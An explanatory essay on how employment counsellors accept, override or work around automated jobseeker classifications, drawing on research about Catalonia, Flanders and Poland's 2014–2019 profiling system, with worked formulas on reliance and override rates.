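# How employment counsellors accept, adjust or override automated classifications of jobseekers

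## How employment services sort jobseekers

A public employment service is a government agency that registers unemployed people and helps them find work. Many of these agencies sort jobseekers into groups. In Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, a person who loses a job registers with the regional service and answers a questionnaire about work experience and skills. A computer program combines the answers with unemployment rates for the person's occupation and industry to give the person an employability score from 0 to 139 and a place in one of fifteen groups. The group determines which one or two job-search activities the service offers first. *From rules to forests*, by Junquera and Kern, describes this procedure, which can run again, at most once a month, when the registration changes or a programme ends. The counsellor who meets the jobseeker can change the group by hand.

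The help that employment services allocate is largely active labour market programmes, meaning publicly funded training, job placement, wage subsidies and similar support. There is rarely enough for everyone. In Poland in 2011, fewer than 13 percent of registered unemployed people received any such help, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. Polish law gave some groups priority, but by the time of a 2014 reform those groups covered about 90 percent of the unemployed, so staff still had to choose whom to help.

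Counsellors' time is also limited. Some newly unemployed people will soon find work without help, and economists call spending on them deadweight. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019) gives reducing deadweight as a main reason for sorting jobseekers, since it frees resources for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for a long time. The OECD, which published the paper, sees the greatest need for formal groups where jobseekers differ widely, where the service refers them to other providers, or where it has to ration counselling. A group can also carry duties, as it did in the system Poland ran from 2014 to 2019. In Australia and Sweden, the results help to determine what the state pays the outside firms that work with jobseekers, so those firms also have an interest in the outcome.

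### Three ways of sorting

In Germany, at the time of the 2019 review, a counsellor interviewed each new jobseeker for about an hour and then recorded the person as easy or hard to integrate into the labour market. This method relies on the counsellor's judgement, informed by the conversation and any tests or checklists the service supplies. As Junquera and Kern put it, each counsellor has her own model, often an unspoken one. Loxha and Morgandi (2014), in *Profiling the Unemployed*, a review for the World Bank, credit the method with close attention to individual needs. They also argue that two counsellors may judge the same person differently, that outsiders can hardly evaluate the method, and that it requires a lot of staff.

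Fixed rules use only a few facts, such as age, education or time out of work, to assign a jobseeker to a group or give a yes or no. Until October 2018, the employment service of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. The rule was easy to understand, but it favoured people with better prospects, because a young Fleming was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same education. Desiere and colleagues attribute this to political priorities, including a European commitment to help the young. Ireland used to refer people to its employment agency only after six months without work. Loxha and Morgandi point out that this is late for anyone who needed help at the start and treats everyone alike until then.

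Some rule-based systems use points, as the Catalan system does and the Polish one did. Officials decide how much each answer counts, and the program adds up the total. The Catalan weights came from human intuition and were not fitted to data. Rules this elaborate lose some of their main advantage, because counsellors and jobseekers may no longer understand why a person was put in a particular group.

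A statistical risk score often rests on a weighted sum as well. The difference lies in where the weights come from. Analysts take the records of past jobseekers, whose fate they know, and compute the weights that best reproduce what happened. In logistic regression, the most common technique, the estimated probability p that somebody will stay unemployed for long is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

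where each x is a fact about the person, each b is the weight that the analysts estimated for it, and the formula turns any sum, however large or small, into a number between 0 and 1. Flanders, Denmark and New Zealand have used machine-learning methods instead, though tests in Britain and Flanders found that the choice of method made little difference to accuracy. The quality of the data matters more.

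The data cover personal characteristics such as age, readiness for work (skills, experience, health), motivation, and the state of the local labour market. Some services use only administrative records. The Dutch service asked jobseekers to respond to twenty statements about their job search and their view of returning to work, and about 70 percent did. The Flemish service also counts clicks on vacancies on its website. The model estimates a probability, usually of remaining unemployed for more than six or twelve months. Where to set the thresholds between groups is a policy decision, and a government with more money can lower the threshold to help more people without changing the model. According to *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), the Flemish service receives each jobseeker's score 35 days after registration and divides people into four groups, and counsellors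 contact the group at highest risk first.

The accuracy figures that Desiere and colleagues collected, meaning the share of jobseekers a model classified correctly, range from just over 60 percent in Denmark to as much as 86 percent in Ireland. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models predict. In Catalonia, 24 percent of the unemployment spells that began in 2019 lasted a year or more, so a program that predicted a short spell for everyone would have been right 76 percent of the time without identifying anyone at risk of long-term unemployment. Even a good model puts many people in the wrong group, since some of those it marks as high-risk find work quickly and some of those it marks as low-risk do not.

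Few countries use only one method. The Netherlands, for example, used a risk score to decide whom to invite early and a rule to invite everybody after six months. Loxha and Morgandi use the term "data-assisted profiling" only when software informs counsellors, who have the final say. In 2014 they included Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands in this category. Catalan counsellors who can change a jobseeker's group are in much the same position.

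### Street-level bureaucrats

The standard account of why frontline staff matter is Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning room to choose between several permissible decisions. They do not write the law, and politicians and senior officials still set benefit levels and decide which categories of people are eligible. But staff with too many clients and too little time develop routines and shortcuts to cope, and Lipsky argued that these routines, together with thousands of small decisions, become the policy that people experience.

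Stricter rules do not necessarily change this. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations in most American departments were so long and changed so constantly that staff could enforce them only selectively. He also described a rule that Boston's housing authority adopted in 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, which was supposed to remove staff discretion. Applicants would get offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who turned them down went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked sending people where they did not want to live, and they worried about the elderly poor whites whom they had traditionally favoured. The rule formally stayed in place, but the staff recovered their discretion. They interpreted the exceptions generously and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went astray in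 the general overload, so an employee could help an applicant by finding the right one. Managers of individual projects also failed to report vacancies.

Lipsky gave three reasons to expect discretion in any frontline public service job. Some situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance. The public wants officials to respond to each person as well as be impartial. Discretion also gives staff self-respect and lets clients believe that staff can help them.

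### What computers do to discretion

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that the street-level bureaucrat had disappeared from some agencies. They traced the history of student grants in the Netherlands, where officials once knew many of their students and decided more or less as they saw fit. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A girl got less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

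The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters. Automating each step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. In practice they accepted it. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided applications without officials, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call an agency a screen-level bureaucracy when its staff handle cases through a computer, and a system-level bureaucracy when staff no longer handle individual cases.

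On their account, discretion survives, but system designers, legal staff and IT experts now exercise it, because they must decide what a vague term in a statute means before a program can apply it. For instance, the designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court rejected. Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) have since extended the argument to agencies that use data science to steer their resources and interventions.

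Bovens and Zouridis's argument about automation fits employment services only in part. They confined it to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases, and they expected automation to go furthest where the law has an if/then form, such as a rule that depends on whether a student's parents earn more than a certain sum. Choosing between a course and a wage subsidy for a particular jobseeker takes judgement, and the counsellor usually still meets the person. An employment service whose software proposes a group resembles the Dutch student grants office of about 1980, when officials were still involved in decisions.

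Other researchers doubt that discretion simply moves from one group of people to another. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, sorted the literature into a "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces the choices of frontline staff, and an "enablement thesis", that it also gives them new resources. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) distinguish "digital" from "analogic" discretion. They found that a digital tool gave frontline workers more information about people than before, but that the workers used it only in part and preferred to deal with clients in the traditional way. In Poland, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the profiling algorithm with the law behind it and found discrepancies well beyond what translation into code requires. They traced these largely to the labour ministry and the employment services, so programmers had not become the new policymakers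 there. This is a single case with an unusually simple algorithm, but it is evidence against the assumption that automation takes power away from ministries.

### Limiting discretion or keeping it

The argument for limiting counsellors' discretion begins with equal treatment, because a program applies the same weights to everybody. The decisions about the student with the car and the girl who could sew both depended on one official's opinions, and another official might have decided otherwise.

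Staff short of time may also favour easy cases, which researchers call creaming. Volckmar-Eeg (2021), in *Emotional creaming*, describes it as a recognised way to ration scarce resources, in which staff give priority to clients they consider likely to succeed. Gjersøe and Strand, in *The Street-Level Organisation in-between Employer Needs and Client Needs*, describe creaming by motivation in Norway's employment and welfare service. Loxha and Morgandi warn that private contractors face a similar temptation. Creaming defeats the purpose of sorting, because the people who look most likely to succeed are often those who would have found work without help.

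In survey experiments with Swedish employment officers, however, Lundin and Häggblom (2022), in *Deservingness and street-level decision-making*, found that officers gave more working time to jobseekers in greater need. A uniform rule can also make more errors for some groups than for others, and counsellors who follow it repeat those errors. Junquera and Kern cite a study of a simple rule-based model in Belgium that marked some people as high-risk who then found work. It made this error more often for foreigners than for Belgians.

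The argument for keeping counsellors' discretion is that forms leave out relevant information. The Catalan points system, for example, does not count earlier spells of unemployment, which a counsellor may well hear about early in an interview. But a form can also affect what the counsellor hears. Lipsky reports a study by Carl Hosticka of legal-aid lawyers who built their interviews around intake forms while clients kept trying to tell their stories in their own way. In interviews averaging 35 minutes, the lawyers interrupted an average of 10.4 times and the clients 3.8 times. Clients whose problem did not match a box on the form had little chance to say so, and so the lawyers found that most cases were of a familiar type.

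Bovens and Zouridis are fairly optimistic about automation but acknowledge a danger they call digital rigidity. For example, Dutch prosecutors could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. When automated fines replaced the old procedure in 1990, prosecutors lost that option. The remedies Bovens and Zouridis propose include hardship clauses, which allow exceptions where a rule produces a plainly unjust result, and a guarantee that a member of staff will look at an individual's situation on request.

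Bovens and Zouridis were not sure that letting staff correct the software would secure both consistency and attention to the individual. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions, but most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They suggest in a footnote that the screen-level bureaucracy is perhaps only the third-best option. Much depends on whether and when staff use their power to correct the software. Dutch grants officials pressed the button to accept their system's result. Catalan counsellors changed the jobseeker's assigned group in 20 percent of cases, according to a 2017 evaluation that Junquera and Kern cite, and 45 percent of them thought the system's efficacy low or moderate.

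## What counts as overriding a classification

An override is a counsellor's recorded decision to replace the classification the software proposed. Catalan counsellors overrode classifications when they changed them by hand. Polish counsellors could also override the computed result, which placed each person in profile I (the best job prospects), II or III (the worst, with access to few programmes). *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the counsellor chose a different profile and typed a reason, while a green warning on the screen reminded her that the system registered every change.

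*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as mediating an algorithm's output with the competence and authority to change it. A counsellor who could change a classification but leaves it as it is after studying the case may meet this definition, but she has not overridden the classification.

Counsellors can also get the outcome they want without an override, either by altering the information entered into the program or by keeping the classification but treating the jobseeker as if they had a different one. Override statistics don't record either practice. They also don't show how closely, if at all, counsellors examined the classifications they left unchanged.

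### Changing the answers

Input shaping means choosing or interpreting the data entered so that the software produces the result the counsellor wants. The Polish questionnaire gave counsellors many opportunities to do this. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from the office's records. The counsellor asked the other 16 as open questions and ticked the listed answers that seemed to fit. She kept the list of answers hidden, as the ministry advised, so the jobseeker could not check what she had ticked.

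Much of this ticking is ordinary interpretation. One question asked what made it difficult for the jobseeker to take up work, and none of its 22 answers covered homelessness or a criminal record. A counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for homeless people she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the obstacle was the lack of an address, and poor job-search and self-presentation skills if she thought it was hygiene. Her choice may have affected the score, but it was not input shaping, because she was looking for the nearest answer on a form that lacked the right one.

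If she had first decided that the man belonged in profile III and then looked for answers that would put him there, that would be input shaping, even if she could defend each tick on its own. The difference is her purpose, and the file may look identical in both cases. A useful test is whether she would have ticked the same box if it had no effect on his group.

The test also settles some less obvious cases. A jobseeker may say that he would commute for more than an hour and a half each way, but only for good pay. The form has no room for the condition, so the counsellor has to decide whether that counts as a yes. She is interpreting his answer if she goes by what he seems to mean, but shaping the input if she goes by which profile a yes would give him. A counsellor who corrects a wrong date of birth and reruns the program is only repairing the data, even though this may also change the jobseeker's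 group.

Some Polish counsellors made sure that a homeless person was placed in profile III whatever the automatic score. This was an override if the counsellor changed the profile and typed a reason, but not if she picked answers to produce that profile, even though the aim and result were the same. The ministry's handbook expressly allowed overrides when a jobseeker's attitude seemed to contradict his answers.

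### How American caseworkers gamed an assessment

Detailed evidence of input shaping comes from child welfare. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied an agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families and 1,300 children, in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*. Between August 2019 and March 2020, the first author observed 55 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff, including case managers, supervisors and a clinical therapist.

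The state required the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. Caseworkers scored a foster child's needs and recent behaviour within 30 days of the child's arrival and every six months after that. CANS was originally meant to help the people around a child communicate and plan care. The state had since tied other decisions to the scores, including what level of foster home the child should live in and how much money the foster parents received, with more for children with greater needs.

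Eighteen of the 20 interviewees recognised that caseworkers gamed the scores to produce higher payments. Ten said that new caseworkers learned how from colleagues and through experience. The basic payment was low and good foster homes were scarce, so staff feared that foster parents who could not cover their costs would give up the child, and that another move would harm the child. Eight interviewees saw nothing unethical or unsound in the resulting decisions.

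*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a later account of the same tool, adds a case in which the false answer was arguably better than the true one. A child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and one foster parent then had to stop working to care for the child. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores ahead of time. A less sympathetic motive was pressure from foster parents, some of whom regarded the payment for their last child as their standard rate and pushed caseworkers to match it.

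According to Saxena and colleagues, the tool left caseworkers no discretion except what they could regain by gaming the inputs. Their interviews support the slightly weaker claim that changing the scores was easier than using the official way to depart from the result. One supervisor said that staff could request an "exceptional rate" to cover things like transport or therapy. The request took extra time and needed a supervisor's approval, and caseworkers often thought of it only when the assessment was due the next day. Counsellors in an employment service could likewise change the inputs instead of using an override button if the button is too much trouble to use.

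Twelve interviewees said that inflated scores also led to requests for services the children did not need. One case manager described a child in therapy who had to explain that they were not sad. The false scores stayed in the records, where staff used them to track whether children were getting better. In this respect input shaping does more damage than an override, which keeps the original answers and shows that somebody disagreed with the result.

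The study covers one agency, and its figures count people who described the practice, not the assessments caseworkers altered. Money also depended directly on the score, and foster parents had a reason to push for more. Payments seldom depend so directly on which group a jobseeker is placed in. The agency's managers still drew a general lesson for 7ei, a tool they had developed to plan the care of traumatised children. They refused to combine its scores into one index because they expected staff to manipulate an assessment more if it produced a single number.

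### Keeping the label and accepting the result

A counsellor can also leave the label in place but not act on it. Polish law reserved the widest range of help for profile II but let offices extend it to people in profile I in exceptional cases. A senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that staff should use the exception for motivated clients, because those clients were likely to find jobs and improve the office's results, which brought bonuses. These clients got profile II help but remained in profile I, so they appear in the statistics as people whose classification the counsellor accepted.

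The boundary is less clear when a classification only makes a jobseeker eligible for support. A jobseeker in profile II, for example, could apply for a training course but had no guarantee of a place. A counsellor who turns him down because the budget has run out is still acting within the classification. She disregards it only if she withholds something it requires for his group or, as with the routine use of an exception, provides something it would normally rule out.

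Acceptance also covers very different behaviour. One counsellor may read the file, form her own view and find that it matches the software's classification, while another may accept the classification without checking it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticises research that records only whether people accepted or rejected a program's output, because this cannot distinguish independent agreement from reliance.

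Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by counting only the cases in which the person's own judgement differs from the program's. Their reliance level is

γ = Pr(final decision = program's result, given that program's result ≠ person's own judgement).

If a counsellor with 100 cases privately disagrees with the software in ten, accepts its classification in eight of those and overrides it in two, her override rate is 2 percent and her reliance level is 80 percent. A colleague with the same number of cases who disagrees in only two and overrides both has the same override rate but a reliance level of zero.

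Calculating γ requires a record of the counsellor's judgement before she saw the classification. Experimenters can get this by having participants first judge each case without the classification. An employment service that shows the classification straight away cannot recover that initial judgement later.

Even γ does not show whether the person was right to give way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A high rate of agreement with a program can reflect either good or bad judgement. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so this research is more useful for learning how to measure reliance than for understanding how experienced counsellors behave.

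### Reading an override rate

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of classified cases. A low rate may occur because the tool is seldom wrong, or because counsellors do not look at the result or are afraid to change it. Input shaping also lowers the rate, because a counsellor who has chosen answers that produce the classification they want does not need to override it. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found staff in Poland who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and who worked around it without openly correcting it.

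High override rates are also hard to interpret, because the tool may be poor or counsellors may be moving people they like into better groups. To find out which, an office would need other evidence, such as assessments by a second counsellor who interviews a random sample of jobseekers without seeing their earlier answers or their group.

The share of cases changed is also easy to confuse with the share of staff who have ever changed one. In Poland, counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases, on the ministry's figures, yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had done so at least once. These numbers fit together without difficulty. If every counsellor overrides each case with a probability of 0.58 percent, her chance of having made at least one override after n cases is

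1 − (1 − 0.0058)ⁿ.

After 117 cases, about 49 percent of staff would have overridden at least once, and after 234 cases, 74 percent. The share therefore rises as cases accumulate, even if nobody's behaviour changes. It is a useful measure of how many staff have ever used the option, but it gives almost no information about how many jobseekers were affected.

### How many errors overrides can remove

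Suppose that there are two groups and that every jobseeker truly belongs in one of them. The software errs in a share e of cases, counsellors override a share r, and a share p of those overrides is right. Correct overrides remove rp from the error rate. The rest turn a right result into a wrong one and add r(1 − p). The new error rate is

e − rp + r(1 − p) = e − r(2p − 1).

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. If a tool errs in 20 percent of cases, a counsellor who overrides cases at random will be right 20 percent of the time and will make the results worse. To improve them, she needs enough information to pick out cases where the tool is more likely to be wrong than right.

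At the Polish override rate, counsellors would override 58 of 10,000 classifications. If the software puts 20 percent of jobseekers in the wrong group, 2,000 of those classifications are errors. Even if all 58 overrides are right, they correct only 2.9 percent of the errors and leave 1,942. The table compares this with an override rate of 20 percent.

| Share of overrides that are right | New error rate if r = 0.58% | New error rate if r = 20% |
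|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.42% | 0% |
| 75% | 19.71% | 10% |
| 50% | 20.00% | 20% |
| 25% | 20.29% | 30% |

At the Polish rate, the quality of the overrides has little effect on the overall result, although it matters a great deal to the 58 people. At a rate of 20 percent, the effect would be large. But the 2.9 percent figure depends on the assumed error rate. If the tool erred in only 1 percent of cases, 58 correct overrides would remove more than half of the errors.

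Errors can remain because counsellors override too rarely or because they override the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. In two hypothetical offices, the tool errs in 20 percent of cases, and the counsellors' own first judgement is right in all of those. One office overrides 5 percent of cases, always correctly, and is left with 15 percent errors because it defers to the tool too often. The other overrides 20 percent but gets only half of them right, so it introduces as many errors as it corrects and still has 20 percent errors. Telling its staff to override more would not help. Guo and colleagues measure both losses by how much harm the mistakes do, since a wrong choice between two almost equally good options does little.

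With three groups, an override can replace one wrong group with another. A counsellor may be right that a woman does not belong in profile I but put her in III when she belongs in II. If b is the share of overrides that make a correct classification wrong, the new error rate is e − r(p − b), and p and b need not add up to one. Suppose the error rate is 20 percent and counsellors override 10 percent of cases. If half of the overrides correct an error, 30 percent replace one error with another and 20 percent make a correct classification wrong, the error rate falls to 17 percent. The two-group formula would show no improvement. Counting errors also gives them all equal weight, although a Polish jobseeker wrongly placed in profile III lost access to most programmes and one wrongly placed in profile I lost much less.

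The formula cannot be used when no fact determines which group is correct. A service that predicts long-term unemployment can wait a year and check its prediction, though the help it gives in the meantime may change the outcome. But Polish law contained no criteria for who belonged in which profile. The algorithm supplied the only definition of the profiles, so neither e nor p had a clear value. Researchers could still have asked whether counsellors treated similar people alike, or whether people did better in the group a counsellor had chosen. A count of overrides would have measured only how often counsellors and software had a recorded disagreement.

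### When a counsellor will override

A simple rule helps to explain why a counsellor who doubts a result may still leave it alone. She overrides when

q × V > T + s × C.

Here q is the counsellor's estimate of the chance that the result is wrong, and V is the value she places on correcting it. T is the time this takes, s is the chance that somebody will question her decision, and C is the burden that questioning would place on her.

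Suppose a counsellor would give up 20 minutes of her working day to put a jobseeker in the right group. Changing the profile and typing the reason takes four minutes. There is a 10 percent chance that a manager asks about it, which would take her an hour, or six minutes on average. The total is ten minutes, half of the 20 she would give up, so she overrides if she thinks the result is more likely wrong than right. If the chance of being questioned rises to 30 percent, the total becomes 22 minutes, and she leaves the result alone even when she is certain it is wrong.

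*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model with a flat penalty for any departure from a recommendation. In the main version of the model, the decision-maker incurs an extra penalty only if the departure turns out to be a mistake. For example, a judge might think it equally bad to jail a harmless defendant and to free one who reoffends. Without a recommendation, this judge releases anyone whose risk of reoffending is 50 percent or less. If the program advises jail, and freeing a reoffender against that advice feels three times as bad as doing so without it, the limit drops to 25 percent. The judge then jails defendants whose risk falls between the two limits because releasing them by mistake would feel worse than it would have without the advice.

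There is some evidence that this happens. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright considers the results consistent with judges feeling less liable for a mistake when the algorithm had recommended the same decision. Counsellors face less public anger than judges, so the effect may differ in size for them.

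The rule leaves out the harm of a mistaken override. If the counsellor gives that harm the same weight as the benefit of a correction, the left side becomes (2q − 1) × V, and in the first example she would need to be more than 75 percent sure. The rule also takes q as given, but forming a view of the case takes work, and a counsellor with no time to read the file may never doubt the classification. V is the value that she or her office places on a correction, and it can reflect a bonus as easily as the jobseeker's interests.

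Counsellors also do not decide alone. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shape frontline oversight in Poland. Some of these fit into T or C, but a manager's instruction or a shared idea of what good counsellors do may influence a decision without the counsellor weighing any drawbacks.

The rule also compares overriding only with acceptance, but the American caseworkers had a third option, which was to change the scores when requesting an exceptional rate was too much trouble. If an employment service makes overriding harder, some of the drop in recorded overrides may therefore come from counsellors altering answers instead.

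## Poland's profiling system and how rarely its results were changed

Poland's labour ministry began work on a profiling system in June 2012, when the country had more than two million unemployed people. The ministry could not tell local employment offices whom to help, because the offices had belonged to local government since 2000. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry saw an algorithm as a way to regain some influence over those choices. Staff from the offices helped to design it, and some of them hoped it would reduce the number of people with a claim on scarce programmes. They were thinking of people who they believed registered only for the free public health insurance that comes with unemployed status.

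Every office had to use the system from 2014 until 2019. Counsellors could change its results but rarely did. Ministry officials and office staff had themselves devised the points scale that determined the profiles, and the ministry had adjusted it so that each group would be the size it had chosen in advance.

### From 24 answers to a profile

The eight answers from the office's records covered age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, time out of work, and any refused offers or missed appointments. The software also needed all 16 answers from the counsellor's interview before it could propose a profile. Anyone who refused to take part lost their unemployed status.

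Each answer, or combination of answers, was worth 0 to 8 points, and more points meant lower "employability". Most of the points below come from *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, and the score for foreign languages comes from *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021).

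| Question | Some of the answers, with points |
|---|---|
| Education | Lower secondary or less: 8. Higher: 0 |
| Foreign languages | None: 7 |
| Time out of work | 24 months or longer: 6. Under 6 months: 0 |
| Age | 50 or over: 5. From 25 to 39: 0 |
| Sex | Woman: 1. Man: 0 |
| Place of residence | Village far from the labour market: 5. Large town: 0 |
| Main reason for registering | Pre-retirement benefit: 8. Health insurance: 4. Training or similar help: 0 |
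| Would you register if you already had health insurance? | No: 4. Yes: 0 |
| Do you expect to find work on your own soon? | No, the office should find it: 7. Yes, with the office's support: 0 |
| Have you prepared a job application in the last month? | No: 4. Yes: 0 |
| Would you work for the minimum wage or stay out of work? | Stay out of work: 7. Work under certain conditions: 1. Work: 0 |
| When could you start? | Cannot tell: 8. Immediately: 0 |

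The software then formed two sums. "Distance from the labour market" (D) covered obstacles such as age, education and place of residence, while "readiness to enter or return to the labour market" (R) covered motivation. On Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur's account, the software multiplied the sums by coefficients, which can be written as

score = aD + bR,

and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a simpler calculation, equivalent to setting both coefficients to 1. A total of up to 22 points led to profile I, 23 to 59 points to profile II, and 60 or more to profile III. The maximum was 155. Only a man could score zero, because every woman received a point for her sex.

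An imaginary woman of 52 left school after lower secondary education, speaks no foreign language and has been out of work for more than two years. Her file alone gives her 27 points, enough for profile II. She lives in a remote village (5 points), registered mainly for health insurance (4) and would not have registered if she had already been insured (4). She thinks the office should find her a job (7), has not prepared an application in the past month (4) and would accept the minimum wage only under certain conditions (1).

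That makes 52 points. If the other answers add nothing and the counsellor ticks that she can start immediately, the simpler calculation leaves her in profile II. If she hesitates and the counsellor ticks that she cannot say when she could start, she has 60 points and goes into profile III.

The counsellor then accepted or changed the proposed profile. The jobseeker had no right to appeal it and did not necessarily know about it. One person told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the questions had come as a surprise, and then asked the interviewer what the profiles were.

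### What each profile opened and closed

People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including careers advice, training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and grants to start a business. In return they had to cooperate with the office, and those who refused could lose their registration and every entitlement that depended on it. Profile I gave access mainly to job placement, though offices could make exceptions.

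People in profile III could not use the regular programmes. Offices could legally refer them to outside providers or to two kinds of optional programme, but outside provision was scarce and offices rarely ran the optional programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. People in profile III did have one advantage, since they kept their health insurance without having to look for work.

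In one office, counsellors met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A counsellor there called this "a big plus", because short visits didn't waste her time or the jobseeker's and left more time for people she could help. A mistaken assignment to profile III kept somebody who wanted a training course from getting one, but somebody too ill to work who mainly needed insurance might have preferred that profile.

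### Fixed shares instead of measured need

The law required help to be appropriate to the person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors for counsellors to consider, such as the person's reasons for registering and readiness to adapt to the labour market, but gave them no weights. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the regulation came after the algorithm. The ministry and staff from eight offices had a first version of the algorithm ready in January 2013, tested a questionnaire in 24 offices that summer and finished the algorithm in early December. The ministry published the draft regulation on 30 December. One participant said the team had worked "a bit in the dark" because the planned law was secret.

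The team settled the questions and first scores by discussion, drawing mostly on its own experience. At an early stage, each answer had a letter instead of points. Each letter stood for one of the three profiles, and the most frequent letter determined the jobseeker's profile. A statistician joined later and adjusted the formula to put 20 percent of the unemployed in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. An internal report justified this split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations" and the experience of those involved.

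In 2015 the ministry raised the target share of the unemployed in profile II, the new priority group, from 60 to 70 percent, leaving 15 percent for each of the other two profiles. It expected the change to affect the classification of more than ten percent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people by its own report. Neither parliament nor the public knew about the change. The old priority groups had contained about 90 percent of the unemployed, so both targets meant a smaller priority group, and there was no public debate about who should leave it.

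Nobody had estimated how likely people in each profile were to find work. The designers instead treated employability as a hidden trait, much as a psychologist treats mathematical ability, and tried to measure it through the answers. They judged the quality of each scale by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that indicates how strongly the answers to a set of questions go together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²).

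Here k is the number of questions, σᵢ² is the variance of the points on question i, and σ² is the variance of the total. Alpha is high when people who score many points on one question also tend to score many on the others. A high value does not show that the questions measure employability, or any single thing.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the designers changed the points to raise alpha. For the readiness scale, alpha rose from 0.395 in the pilot to above the usual standard of 0.7. For the distance scale, it was still below 0.6 in late 2014, though a simulation with new points gave 0.661. Because the points were set this way, jobseekers got 7 points for speaking no foreign language but only 2 for being out of work for one to two years. The model also reversed cause and effect by treating a person's age or place of residence as a symptom of a hidden distance from the labour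 market.

The criticism is persuasive, but the profiles did take account of real obstacles to finding work, since poor education, disability and long unemployment all added points. The cut-offs are harder to defend, because nothing showed that training might help a person with 59 points but would be useless to someone with 60.

The formula did not produce the planned shares. At the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, about 2 percent of the unemployed were in profile I, 63 to 68 percent in profile II and 29 to 35 percent in profile III. The answers counsellors entered must therefore have differed from those the statistician had used to tune the formula. Counsellors may have recorded answers differently once the profile had consequences. The mix of jobseekers may also have changed, since people who stay registered when unemployment falls tend to have the greatest difficulties.

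### The override record

The published figures on overrides come from different periods, and most of them describe the first months.

| Finding | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles | First six months, 2014 | Ministry report of 2014, repeated in a 2015 letter to offices |
| 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one profile | Early data | The same letter |
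| 51.7 percent of counsellors had changed none | First six months, 2014 | Ministry report of 2014 |
| 32 percent of offices had changed none | First six months, 2014 | Ministry report of 2014 |
| Counsellors changed fewer than 4 percent of profiles | Probably up to 2016 | Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022 |
| 33 percent of counsellors never or mostly did not change a result that seemed wrong | 2019 | Survey in 190 offices |

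About half of the counsellors had changed a profile. The shares who had and had not done so add up to 101 percent, so one of them may be wrong or come from a slightly different count. The early months were also unusual, because offices had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals, and counsellors had only minutes for each interview.

Almost a third of offices recorded no overrides. If overrides had occurred at random, with the same probability of 0.58 percent in every case, an office that profiled 1,000 people would have had a chance of (1 − 0.0058)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.3 percent, of recording none. Most offices had far more than 1,000 registered unemployed people. Something about the offices themselves, such as local instructions or habits, must have affected how often overrides occurred.

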